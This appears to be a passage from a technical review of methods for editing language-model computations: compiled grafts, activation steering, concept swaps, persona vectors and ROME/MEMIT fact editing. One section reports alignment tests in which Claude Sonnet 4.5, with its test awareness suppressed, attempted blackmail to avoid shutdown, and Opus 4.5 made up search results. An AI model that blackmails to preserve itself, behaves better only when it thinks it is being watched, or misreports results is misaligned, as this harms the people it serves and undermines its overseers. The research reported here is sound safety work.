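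The comparison with training is the most useful part of this work for anyone who wants to write weights. Shaw and colleagues trained transformers to determine whether a string contains an odd number of ones, using strings of up to 20 digits, and tested them on strings of 21 to 40. The networks handled some longer strings but failed when a string had more ones than any training string. They behaved as if they counted all the ones at once and looked up whether the total was odd. A network that works this way needs a separate entry for each total, and it could not have learned the entry for 25 ones from strings of at most 20 digits.

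To test this explanation, the researchers wrote the counting method as a program, removed every rule that the training examples didn't need, and compiled the rest. They also trained networks to copy the full program's intermediate steps on the same examples. The reduced program and the trained networks failed in the same way, while the full program, when compiled, got everything right. A compiler can therefore put a rule into the weights even when the training data don't determine it, but training on those data, however much, can't be relied on to do so.

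One can also compile an interpreter into a transformer once and supply the program as part of the input, so that running a new program doesn't require changing the weights. Shaw and colleagues did this for SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction that subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different place in the program if the result is zero or negative. With unlimited memory, this instruction is enough for any computation.

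AdderBoard, which Ahmed describes, is a public leaderboard for the smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers. It accepts both trained and hand-coded entries, and people have built some of them with coding agents. A hand-coded entry shows only that a transformer with that few weights can add. A trained entry of the same size is a stronger result about learning because it also shows that an optimiser can find weights that work.

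### A compiled calculator beside a language model

Most people who want a network to add reliably also want it to interpret the question, which requires combining compiled parts with trained ones. Nanda's group, which found the wave method for modular addition, did this on a small scale. Lindner and colleagues recount that the group replaced parts of its trained transformer with idealised versions of the same computation, and that this could improve the transformer's performance. The replacements could fit because the group had already worked out which waves the neighbouring parts produced and took as input.

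In *Mastering Symbolic Operations*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2023) used Tracr to compile modules for addition, subtraction and a few text operations, and attached them to full language models without any such knowledge. The addition module finds the plus sign, right-aligns the two numbers and adds the digits in each column. A second module handles the carries, running a number of times equal to the length of the text. For 58 + 67, the columns give 0, 11, 15, and one round of carrying turns these into 1, 2, 5. For 999 + 1, the columns give 0, 9, 9, 10, and the carry needs three rounds to reach the first column.

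The modules work on the text and leave the language model's residual stream untouched. The model gives each possible next token a score strictly between 0 and 1, while a module gives its chosen token exactly 1 and all others 0. The module's scores are multiplied by a switch, which is either 0 or 1. When the switch is 1, the module's token always has the highest score and is chosen, and when it is 0, the model writes as usual. In one of the paper's examples, a model working out 364425 − 216582 might write 148843, and the subtraction module replaces this with the correct 147843.

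The researchers tested this on word problems with large numbers, using two sizes of Llama 2 and GLM-130B. They compared it with having the model reason in words and with PAL, in which the model writes Python code for an ordinary computer to run. On problems that mix addition and subtraction, average accuracy was 9.3% with reasoning in words, 14.8% with PAL and 22.2% with the modules. The gains were smaller on problems that needed only addition (18.8% to 21.2%) or only subtraction (12.0% to 15.6%). On addition alone, the smaller Llama did better with PAL (18.7%) than with the modules (12.5%).

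These results are less impressive than the mixed scores suggest. All the mixed scores are multiples of one eighteenth, so that test may have contained only 18 problems. If so, the larger Llama's rise from 16.7% to 33.3% amounts to three more correct answers. Accuracy also stayed low even though the module adds correctly. The language model still had to read the problem and choose which numbers to add, and the module can't help with that.

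The graft seems to have had few side effects. Adding modules unrelated to the task rarely reduced accuracy, and running time rose by only 1% to 3%. This is to be expected because the graft leaves the language model's weights unchanged and can be switched off. But keeping the two parts separate also makes this a weak example of editing a network. Weng and colleagues call the separation a significant limitation and would prefer a single dense network that combines both parts.

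Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, object that the system relies on hand-written rules to decide when a module takes over, and they question its advantage over running ordinary code. Weng and colleagues' modules do have two advantages, since they work with models too small to write Python and gradients can pass through them in later training. But for a model that can already call a calculator, the second criticism seems right, because the compiled weights do the same job and take more work to build.

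### Training a language model to hold a program's variables

Vergara-Browne and Soto wanted the language model to run the algorithm in its own layers. They used Tracr to compile programs for three tasks (Shuffle-Dyck, counting the x's in a string, and adding whole numbers), then fine-tuned GPT-2-large to imitate each program.

During training, the compiled model and GPT-2-large process the same input. A learned matrix projects GPT-2's residual stream down to the size of the compiled model's stream. Training rewards GPT-2 when this projection points in the same direction as the compiled model's activations after each layer. It also rewards right answers on the task and penalises changes in GPT-2's predictions on ordinary web text, so that GPT-2 keeps its general abilities.

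GPT-2 could still hold the program's variables in one part of its stream and work out the answer in another. To discourage this, the researchers took the output of the last layer that imitates the program and replaced everything except the part holding the program's variables with the corresponding values from a different example. The later layers could then get reliable information about the current input only from the program's variables.

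On inputs like those in training, accuracy rose from 0% to 99.9% for brackets, from 0% to 99.2% for counting and from 0.1% to 95.0% for addition. Ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better on all three, at 100%, 99.8% and 99.7%. It used the same protection for general abilities but no compiled program. The program's variables affected the answers, since adding noise to them harmed performance much more than adding noise in random directions.

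General abilities changed little. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, went from 569.7 to at most 572.4 on a collection of Shakespeare. The original model already predicted this text very poorly, so it may not be a sensitive test of damage. Vergara-Browne and Soto report that performance held up on three other language tasks.

If GPT-2 had really acquired the algorithms, it should also have handled unfamiliar inputs, at least those within a program's scope. The results, in percent correct, were mixed:

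| Task | Unfamiliar input | With compiled program | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | Almost balanced | 96.6 | 75.3 |
| Brackets | Three times as long | 98.5 | 88.6 |
| Brackets | An additional kind of bracket | 99.1 | 84.3 |
| Addition | Carries that cascade | 47.8 | 49.1 |
| Addition | Four-digit numbers | 0.9 | 6.6 |
| Addition | Decimals | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Counting | Nothing but x's | 21.9 | 33.3 |
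| Counting | Three times as long | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Counting | Every y replaced by z | 4.6 | 3.0 |

The bracket results are good evidence that the compiled program changed what GPT-2 learned, although each experiment used only one random seed. The results on the other two tasks suggest that it didn't. The trained model got about four in five strings containing only x's wrong, though a program that counts x's would process them correctly.

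The likely explanation is that training rewarded GPT-2 for having the right variables at each layer but did not require it to compute one from another by the program's rules, so on familiar inputs it can produce them in some other way. Vergara-Browne and Soto acknowledge that the model does not seem to represent the same variables when inputs differ radically from its training data, and they suggest that future work should also transfer the causal links between variables. An optimiser chose every weight that changed, and the compiled program supplied detailed training targets, so their method is not strictly a graft.

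### What a graft needs from the trained model

All these methods work only if someone can write the algorithm down. This is easy for addition and bracket matching, but Weiss and colleagues do not expect anyone to write a strong language model or a translation system in RASP, since nobody can write one in any other programming language either. Even small circuits in language models often do things that RASP cannot express. For example, the year circuit in GPT-2 Small only shifts probabilities, whereas a RASP program returns one definite answer at each position.

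Even a graft that implements a simple algorithm has to read its inputs from the trained model's residual stream, where features can overlap. Tracr's fraction program reads `is_x` from a dimension that contains nothing else. Suppose a trained model instead represents "this token is x" along the direction (0.6, 0.8), at strength 1, and an unrelated feature along (1, 0). If the token is not an x but the unrelated feature is active at strength 2, a graft that reads along (0.6, 0.8) gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, more than the 1 it would get from a real x. Gradient descent can adjust a trained layer to allow for such overlaps, but the designer of a graft compiled for clean inputs has to know about them and correct for them.

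Most trained transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it, but Tracr's models do not. If a graft stores the value 1/3 in the stream, rescaling changes it to a number that depends on everything else in the stream at that position. Tokenization can also be incompatible with the graft. A compiled adder built for one digit per token cannot process "312" if the language model encodes it as a single token.

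Stored facts pose a different problem because they can interfere with each other. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, a language model wrote facts into a transformer, which then gave worse answers than a keyword search through the sentences stating those facts. Changing one fact could also change others.

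## What can be changed by editing activations while the network runs?

Changing activations that a network already produces and uses avoids the problem of fitting a graft into it. Such an edit is easy to undo, so trying one carries little risk. Researchers have changed a model's tone, the subject of its answers and single steps in its reasoning this way, though some of these edits were much more precise than others.

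### Adding a vector

A steering vector is usually the difference between two average activations. Suppose a layer has two dimensions, and its average activation is (4, 3) on formal sentences and (1, −1) on informal ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing by its length of 5 gives v = (0.6, 0.8). While the model writes, extra code replaces each activation x at that layer with x′ = x + αv. A positive α should make the text more formal, and a negative α should make it less formal.

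The subtraction cancels what the two groups have in common but keeps every average difference between them. If most of the formal sentences were about law, the vector would also push the model towards law.

A large α can also obscure the differences between inputs. For example, two inputs might have activations (5, 0) and (0, 5), which are at right angles. With α = 1 they become (5.6, 0.8) and (0.6, 5.8), which later layers can still distinguish easily. With α = 100 they become (65, 80) and (60, 85), only about 4 degrees apart. After the usual rescaling, the next layer would get almost the same vector for both inputs.

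In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) varied the steering strength α in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. As α grew, the answers had less and less to do with the user's request. The chosen concept became steadily more prominent when they steered at later layers, but at earlier layers it became more prominent and then faded. Useful values of α are large enough to bring out the concept but small enough to keep the answer relevant, and people usually find them by trial and error.

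### Clamping a feature

A sparse autoencoder provides a long list of directions, many of them already labelled. Instead of adding a fixed amount of one direction, an editor can clamp the corresponding feature, which means holding it at a chosen strength.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the steps. The code runs the autoencoder on x to get the strength of every feature, and records the difference between x and the rebuilt vector. It then changes one feature's strength from z to α, rebuilds the vector, and adds the recorded difference back, so that the autoencoder's own errors don't become part of the edit. Everything except the chosen feature cancels, which leaves

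x′ = x + (α − z)d

where d is the feature's direction. If the feature has strength 3 and the target is 10, the code adds 7d. If the feature is inactive, the code adds 10d. Clamping to zero removes the feature where it is active and does nothing elsewhere, whereas a steering vector with a negative α also pushes on inputs that never had the trait.

The best-known example dates from May 2024, when Anthropic researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they clamped it to ten times its normal maximum, the model began claiming to be the bridge. Anthropic let the public try this version, which mentioned the bridge in answers about unrelated subjects. The edit had high efficacy but poor specificity. It showed convincingly that the feature affects what the model writes, but holding a feature at an extreme value everywhere is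 a crude way to use it.

### Exchanging one concept for another

Swapping one concept for another is a more demanding test than strengthening a concept, because the editor can predict a specific new answer. An early example used Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They gave it only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, yet they could read the position of the discs from its activations. When they edited the activations to flip a disc's colour, the predicted moves mostly changed to ones that were legal on the altered board. Neel Nanda later found that the network represented each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, and that adding a vector to the activations was enough to switch a disc from one to the other.

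In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did something similar with facts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated its MLP layers with 30 million features, few of which are active on any one prompt, and traced which ones contributed to an answer. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin".

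The trace describes only the approximation, so the researchers tested it by intervening in the original model. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas group and activated California features, which they had found using the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento". Swapping in places that are not US states sometimes required a larger edit, perhaps because their features fit less naturally into a circuit for states.

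The effect of an edit can also depend on where in the text it is made. When writing a rhyming couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for "rabbit" at the line break, well before it wrote that word at the end of the second line. At the line break, suppressing the features for "rabbit" and "habit" while activating one for "green" affected the last word. The same edit had no effect at other positions.

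These are good examples of using an account of the mechanism to decide which features to change and predict what should happen. But Lindsey and colleagues chose them as successes, and they estimate that their tracing gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### How often does a swap work?

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports success rates for swaps on larger sets of prompts. Its method, the Jacobian lens, assigns each token in the model's vocabulary a direction at each layer. To find the direction for "spider", the method computes how a small change in an activation would affect the model's tendency to write "spider", either immediately or later in the text. It averages this effect over a thousand prompts so that the direction doesn't depend on one context.

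To swap two concepts with directions s and t, their code works out how much of each the activation contains and exchanges the two amounts. Take s = (1, 0, 0), t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation (4, 0, 7). The activation contains 4 of s and none of t, plus a remainder of (0, 0, 7). After the swap it contains 4 of t, none of s and the same remainder, which gives (2.4, 3.2, 7). The code has to solve for both amounts together because the two directions overlap. Measuring the original activation along t alone would give 2.4, even though it contains none of t.

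Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. When researchers replaced the representation of "spider" in its activations with that of "ant", the output changed to 6. They tested 50 such prompts, each of which depends on an unstated intermediate concept, and replaced that concept with a random one from the same category. The answer matching the replacement became the model's top output in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

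If the spider direction already contained some of the answer 8, the swap might have worked by changing the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers did, typically by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model used the concept to compute the answer.

They also tested whether one swap would work across many questions. Replacing France with China changed the capital, the language and the continent, as intended. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap gave the intended answer 76 times, or 101 times when they doubled its strength. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present along its direction. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere,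 or it may represent them along directions that don't match the words for them.

In a further experiment, Gurnee and colleagues represented each intermediate concept by a difference of averages, much like an ordinary steering vector, and split it into a part made of token directions and a remainder. The first part carried only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also stopped later layers from restoring the concept along the token directions. So most of an averaged vector may contribute little to this kind of reasoning.

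Even a successful swap does not affect everything that depends on the concept. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped Spanish for French in its activations while it read a question about the passage. The model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still wrote Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Similarly, a swap changed the model's stated count of the characters in a line from 46 to 65 but didn't change where the model broke its lines.

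This specificity is good if the goal is to change only what the model reports and reasons with, but the edit does not make the model treat the passage as French in every respect. A test that only asked the model to name the language would not detect that limitation.

### Persona vectors

Character traits are less clearly defined than countries or animals. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors for traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They tested the vectors on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

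According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the persona vector method needs only a plain-language description of a trait. An automatic procedure uses the description to produce responses with and without the trait, and the difference between their average activations is the persona vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it can suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced by accident. Researchers can also measure activations along the vector, without editing them, to see whether the trait is becoming stronger. Later work extracted ten vectors, one for each end of five standard personality dimensions, and combined them to adjust several traits at once. Similar edits can also change how readily a model refuses requests.

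A persona vector is easy to make because it doesn't require knowing how the model produces the trait. That also makes its side effects harder to predict than those of a swap within a known chain of steps. If the sycophantic responses used to make a vector are also longer or more cheerful, the vector may include those properties too.

### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting can also change a model's tone or subject, so Wu and colleagues compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning. They took 500 concepts from the labels of sparse-autoencoder features and made 144 training examples for each. They then used each method to try to make a model include a given concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was.

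The overall score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 3/(½ + 1 + 1) = 1.2, but a single 0 makes the overall score 0. Fluent text about the wrong subject therefore scores 0, and so does a relevant word repeated endlessly. The researchers used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength for each concept and the other half to score it.

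They also tested how well most of the methods could detect a concept in text. In the table, a detection score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction learned for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
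| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe, a direction learned for detection | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting clearly performed best, and most of its lead came from the larger of the two models. ReFT-r1 came closest among the methods that add a direction, but its direction was trained by gradient descent specifically to produce the wanted text. The simple difference of averages was much worse at producing that text, although it was excellent at detection.

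The gap between detecting and steering is clearest with the linear probe. One possible reason is that the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the direction in which the model represents it. Suppose an activation contains the wanted concept along (1, 0) and an unrelated one along (1, 1). Measuring along (1, −1) isolates the wanted concept, because the unrelated one contributes 1 − 1 = 0. But (1, −1) equals 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1), so adding it raises the wanted concept by 2 and also lowers the unrelated one by 1. Sparse autoencoders use one set of directions to detect features and another to rebuild the activation. Jørgensen and Hansen make a similar point about these two sets, and they steer with the second.

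Their paper partly defends sparse autoencoders against AxBench. They suspected that the autoencoders had useful features but poor labels. So they took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by subject, and looked for features that were active in posts with a given tag. They removed rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches. On Gemma-2-9B, the features they found for several of the sites scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting.

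This is good evidence that AxBench underrated the best features. It is weaker evidence that clamping can match fine-tuning, because the LoRA score came from the original AxBench concepts. The new set favoured common subjects with a matching feature, and prompting also scored higher on it than on the original concepts. A fairer test would fine-tune the model on the same new concepts. The method also can't help if the autoencoder has no good feature for what you want.

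Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research. That seems right, since someone who wants a model to write about baseball can ask it to. Prompting is much less useful for finding out whether the model used "Texas" as an intermediate step in reaching "Austin", and AxBench did not test edits made for that purpose.

### Adding a direction to the weights

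The same subtraction works on weights. Fierro and Roger fine-tuned one copy of a model on responses with a trait and another on responses with the opposite trait. Subtracting all the weights of the second copy, θ₋, from those of the first, θ₊, gives the direction w = θ₊ − θ₋. The subtraction cancels anything both copies learned equally, such as the format of the answers. Adding a multiple of w to the original model's weights strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

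In a comparison with weight steering, adding persona vectors to activations was surprisingly weak on sycophancy questions unlike the ones used to make the vectors. Weight steering did better, especially at changing the content of an answer as well as its tone. It was also better at undoing sycophancy that a model had learned from arithmetic problems in which the user's suggested answer was always right. The model was tested on cases in which the user was always wrong.

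In tests of steering towards unethical choices, weight steering carried over better than activation steering to multiple-choice questions that the model answered directly. With activation steering, the model's written reasoning contradicted its final answer more often.

A likely reason is that a weight change, unlike a fixed vector, can affect each input differently. But Fierro and Roger tried only one main kind of activation steering and checked for side effects only with multiple-choice tests. Their method also starts with two rounds of fine-tuning, so the direction still comes from an optimiser.

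Weight directions may also be useful for monitoring. The researchers compared the weight changes from various fine-tuning runs with a direction for malicious behaviour. With a few exceptions, the similarity scores identified the runs on data known to make models broadly misaligned, and this required no examples of a model behaving badly. A single score doesn't show what has gone wrong, though, so it could at most prompt a closer look.

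### Edits in alignment tests

AI companies have begun to edit activations in safety tests before releasing a model. A model may behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's 2025 safety report for Claude Sonnet 4.5, called a system card, describes suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested to see whether it would behave worse.

Gurnee and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on the same model, Sonnet 4.5, using a scenario in which an AI assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. As the model read the emails, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the directions for a list of words about artificial situations, then ran six versions of the scenario 30 times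 each.

Without the edit, the model wrote in its reasoning in 71% of runs that the scenario was a test, and it never attempted blackmail in any run. With the edit, it wrote this in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or 7%. This is fairly strong evidence that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test. The edited model still declined in the great majority of runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, so recognising the test was not the whole reason. The list of words also included general ones such as "testing" and "experimental", so the edit may have removed more than the suspicion of a test.

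Other examples in the same paper come from the system card for Opus 4.5 and the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, a 2026 model. In one, Opus 4.5 was given fabricated search results, ignored them, and reported results it had made up itself. The lens showed "fake" and "injection" while the model read the fabricated results. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model left those results out because it had recognised an attempt to manipulate it. That is plausible, but here they only read the activations. They could test the explanation directly by removing those directions and seeing whether the model then mentioned the fabricated results.

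### Existing parts with different inputs

All the activation edits in these experiments strengthen, weaken or swap representations that the network already has. They add no new computation, because the later layers apply the same weights to different inputs. Swapping spider for ant produces 6 only because Claude's weights already link ants to their number of legs.

An edited network can still do things that no ordinary prompt makes it do. For example, clamping a feature to ten times its normal maximum gives the later layers an input they would never otherwise receive, and their response may be hard to predict. One could also write code that adds a vector only when some other feature is active, but this new rule would be in the added code, not in the network.

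The Texas edit also did not change the weights that the model uses to work out which state Dallas is in. It replaced only the result of that step, so the model answers "Austin" again once the extra code stops running. To make the model permanently place Dallas in California, an editor would have to find and change the weights that connect Dallas with Texas.

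## Can a single fact be rewritten in the weights?

The best-known method for making this kind of permanent change is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle". An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, for example with "Paris". Many of their test edits are deliberately false, because a model may already give a true answer some probability, so getting it to produce that answer proves less.

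### Finding where the model recalls a fact

ROME was developed from causal tracing, a form of patching that runs the model three times on the same sentence. The first run is normal. The second adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, which obscures the building's identity. The third adds the same noise but restores one activation to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carried information about the answer.

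Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at a single place, layer 15 at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. A transformer processes text from left to right, so at that token it has not yet processed "is in the city of". The model therefore seems to retrieve facts about the Space Needle before it processes the words that specify which fact to give.

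Most of the effect came from the MLP layers. Restoring their outputs at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention outputs. When the researchers kept the MLP outputs at that token noisy, restoring the stream in the lowest layers no longer helped. They concluded that the middle MLP layers recognise the subject and add its memorised properties to the stream, and that attention heads in later layers copy the information to the end of the sentence.

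### A matrix that maps keys to values

An MLP layer's second matrix, W, holds the vectors that its neurons add to the stream. ROME treats this matrix as a store of facts. The neuron activations at the end of "Space Needle" are a key k, and the output Wk is the value that W returns for it. (These keys and values have nothing to do with the key and value matrices of attention heads.)

To change a fact, the editor needs a new matrix W′ that returns a new value v for k but changes the outputs for existing keys as little as possible. This problem has an exact solution:

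W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here v − Wk is the change the editor wants in the output for k, and the division makes W′k equal v exactly. The matrix C is the sum of kkᵀ over the existing keys, so it records which directions those keys use. Nobody has a list of the keys that training stored, so Meng and colleagues estimated C by running the model on Wikipedia text. The update is "rank-one" because it is built from only two vectors.

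In the simplest example, W and C are both the identity matrix, k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Then Λ = (−1, 1), and W′ has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). It maps (1, 0) to (0, 1), as intended. It still maps the key (0, 1) to itself, because that key is at right angles to the edited one. But the key (0.8, 0.6), which used to map to itself, now maps to (0, 1.4). If this were the key for another Seattle landmark, its output would undergo 80% of the change meant for the Space Needle.

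ROME uses C to limit this damage. Suppose the existing keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) occur once each and (0.8, 0.6) occurs nine times. The output for the common key now moves only from (0.8, 0.6) to about (0.61, 0.79), but the output for the rare key (0, 1) changes from (0, 1) to about (1.02, −0.02). Because ROME minimises the total disturbance, an edit can still badly distort an unusual fact.

To choose k, Meng and colleagues averaged the neuron activations for the subject's name after 50 random snippets of text, so that the edit wouldn't depend on one context. They used gradient descent to find v, a vector that made the model answer "Paris" when it replaced the layer's output at the end of the name. They added a penalty for changing how the model continued "Space Needle is a", so that the model would still treat the building as a tower.

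The optimiser determines the content of the edit without changing the weights at this stage. A person using ROME knows why the new matrix returns v for k, but usually can't say why this particular v means "in Paris".

### How well one edit works

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts with reworded prompts and questions about neighbouring subjects. A neighbour of the Space Needle would be something else in Seattle, which the model should still place there after the edit. They made 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL and evaluated each one separately. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model gave a higher probability to the correct object than to the alternative. The correct object is the new one for the edited fact and the old one for its neighbours.

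| | Edited prompt | New wordings | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning either spread to the neighbours or failed to carry over to new wordings, whereas ROME did well on both. After an edit that made Pierre Curie's field medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he worked with a fellow physician and invented the first vaccine. It still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit. (That was wrong too, but the edit wasn't to blame.)

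This is strong evidence that a small and fairly specific change can insert a fact. But an edit scores as successful if the new object is more probable than the old one, even if the model would write neither. The scores can also miss damage to ordinary text. Fifteen volunteers compared text from models edited with ROME and with limited fine-tuning. They more often found ROME's text consistent with the new fact, but they also found it somewhat less fluent, a loss the automatic fluency measure hadn't detected.

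ROME's edits work in only one direction. Editing a model to complete "The Space Needle is in" with "Paris" does not make it complete "A famous landmark in Paris is" with "the Space Needle." That requires a separate edit, although a person who learned the first fact would also know the reverse.

### Does it help to know where a fact is?

Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at other layers and tokens. It worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, where causal tracing had found the strongest effects on average. They took this to confirm that these layers store facts.

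Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the same idea fact by fact. If tracing places one fact in layer 5 and another in layer 17, an edit at layer 5 should work better for the first fact than for the second. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model, already got right, and edited each one at nine different layers. Many of the facts appeared to lie outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successors edit.

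To compare facts, they measured the fraction of the lost probability that each restoration recovered. In one trace, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so a restoration that brought it back to 0.462 would score 0.5. They scored edits by how much the new object's probability rose, as a fraction of the maximum possible rise.

The tracing scores barely helped in choosing a layer. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing scores raised this to 94.8%.

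ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there may have been very little variation in edit success for tracing to explain. The last layer probably accounts for much of the 94.7%. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored edits on new wordings and neighbouring subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL or a different method of finding facts.

The researchers also changed the task to make it more like tracing. They tried erasing the true fact, strengthening it, and forcing the model to produce it even when noise hid the subject, rather than inserting a false one. Across all these tasks and four editing methods, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average, and tracing explained at most another 3.2%. Tracing was most useful for forcing the right answer from a noisy subject, a task that is almost the same as the tracing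 procedure and has little practical use.

Their suggested explanation is that many layers could store a given fact and some of them happen to. An edit in one layer can then override what another layer adds. For example, suppose later layers read "Seattle" along (1, 0) and "Paris" along (0, 1), and layer 12 adds (3, 0). If an edit at layer 6 adds (−3, 3), the total is (0, 3), which later layers read as Paris even though layer 12 still adds Seattle. ROME's optimiser is well suited to finding such a vector because it scores each candidate by the model's final answer, which reflects everything the other layers add.

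If this is right, a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited layer held the original fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a language model that isn't a transformer, starts from the observation that any matrix can act as a store of keys and values. An editor could therefore write "Paris" into a matrix that never held "Seattle".

Causal tracing still helped show which token to edit. It pointed to the last token of the subject, and edits there work better than edits at other tokens. Hase and colleagues accept this, but they think that finding where information about an answer is present as the model runs is different from finding where a change will have the best effect. Their experiments used short English prompts and models of at most 6 billion weights, so the result may not hold for other kinds of knowledge or much larger models.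 For choosing which layer to edit, though, I would trust a trial of each layer over a causal trace.

### Thousands of facts

Updating a model usually requires changing more than one fact. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extends ROME to large batches of facts with a method called MEMIT. For each new fact, MEMIT uses gradient descent to find the vector that the residual stream should contain at the end of the subject's name. It then divides the required change among several MLP layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest.

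Within each layer, the update is

Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of K are the new keys, the columns of R are the changes wanted at those keys, and C₀ describes the existing keys. Unlike ROME, this formula doesn't force the new values to come out exactly right. With W and C₀ equal to the identity, the edit from the first example moves the output for (1, 0) only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5). The editor can give C₀ more weight to protect old facts or less weight to insert new ones more firmly.

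MEMIT inserted 10,000 false facts into GPT-J at once. The edited model then gave the new object a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases, and in 88.6% when the prompt was reworded. Neighbouring subjects kept their old objects in 73.7% of cases, compared with 83.5% before editing. ROME, which had to insert the facts one after another, scored about 50% on all three measures, no better than chance, and its scores had begun to fall by 32 edits. MEMIT also worked on GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, with slightly lower scores.

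The same experiment shows why such scores should be checked against the text a model writes. Fine-tuning on the 10,000 facts achieved an efficacy score of 99.4% on the edited prompts, but the resulting model could no longer produce normal text, a failure the score doesn't measure. The model edited with MEMIT produced text about as varied as the original model's.

New facts usually arrive over time, and inserting them in sequence is harder than inserting them in one batch. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time, using 2,000 facts from CounterFact. The score for neighbouring subjects fell steadily as the edits accumulated. With ROME, a single edit could disable the model, and MEMIT was more robust to this. One reason for the steady decline may be that C₀ describes only the keys from before editing began. Unless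 C₀ is updated, each new edit can overwrite the previous ones without penalty.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) limits interference more strictly by restricting each update to the null space of the keys being preserved, which means the directions at right angles to all of them. Suppose the editor wants to preserve the key (0.8, 0.6) in the first example. The only direction at right angles to it is (0.6, −0.8), and an update that acts only on that direction can map (1, 0) to (0, 1) without changing the output for the protected key. However, it also changes the output for the unprotected key (0, 1) to about (1.33, −0.33).

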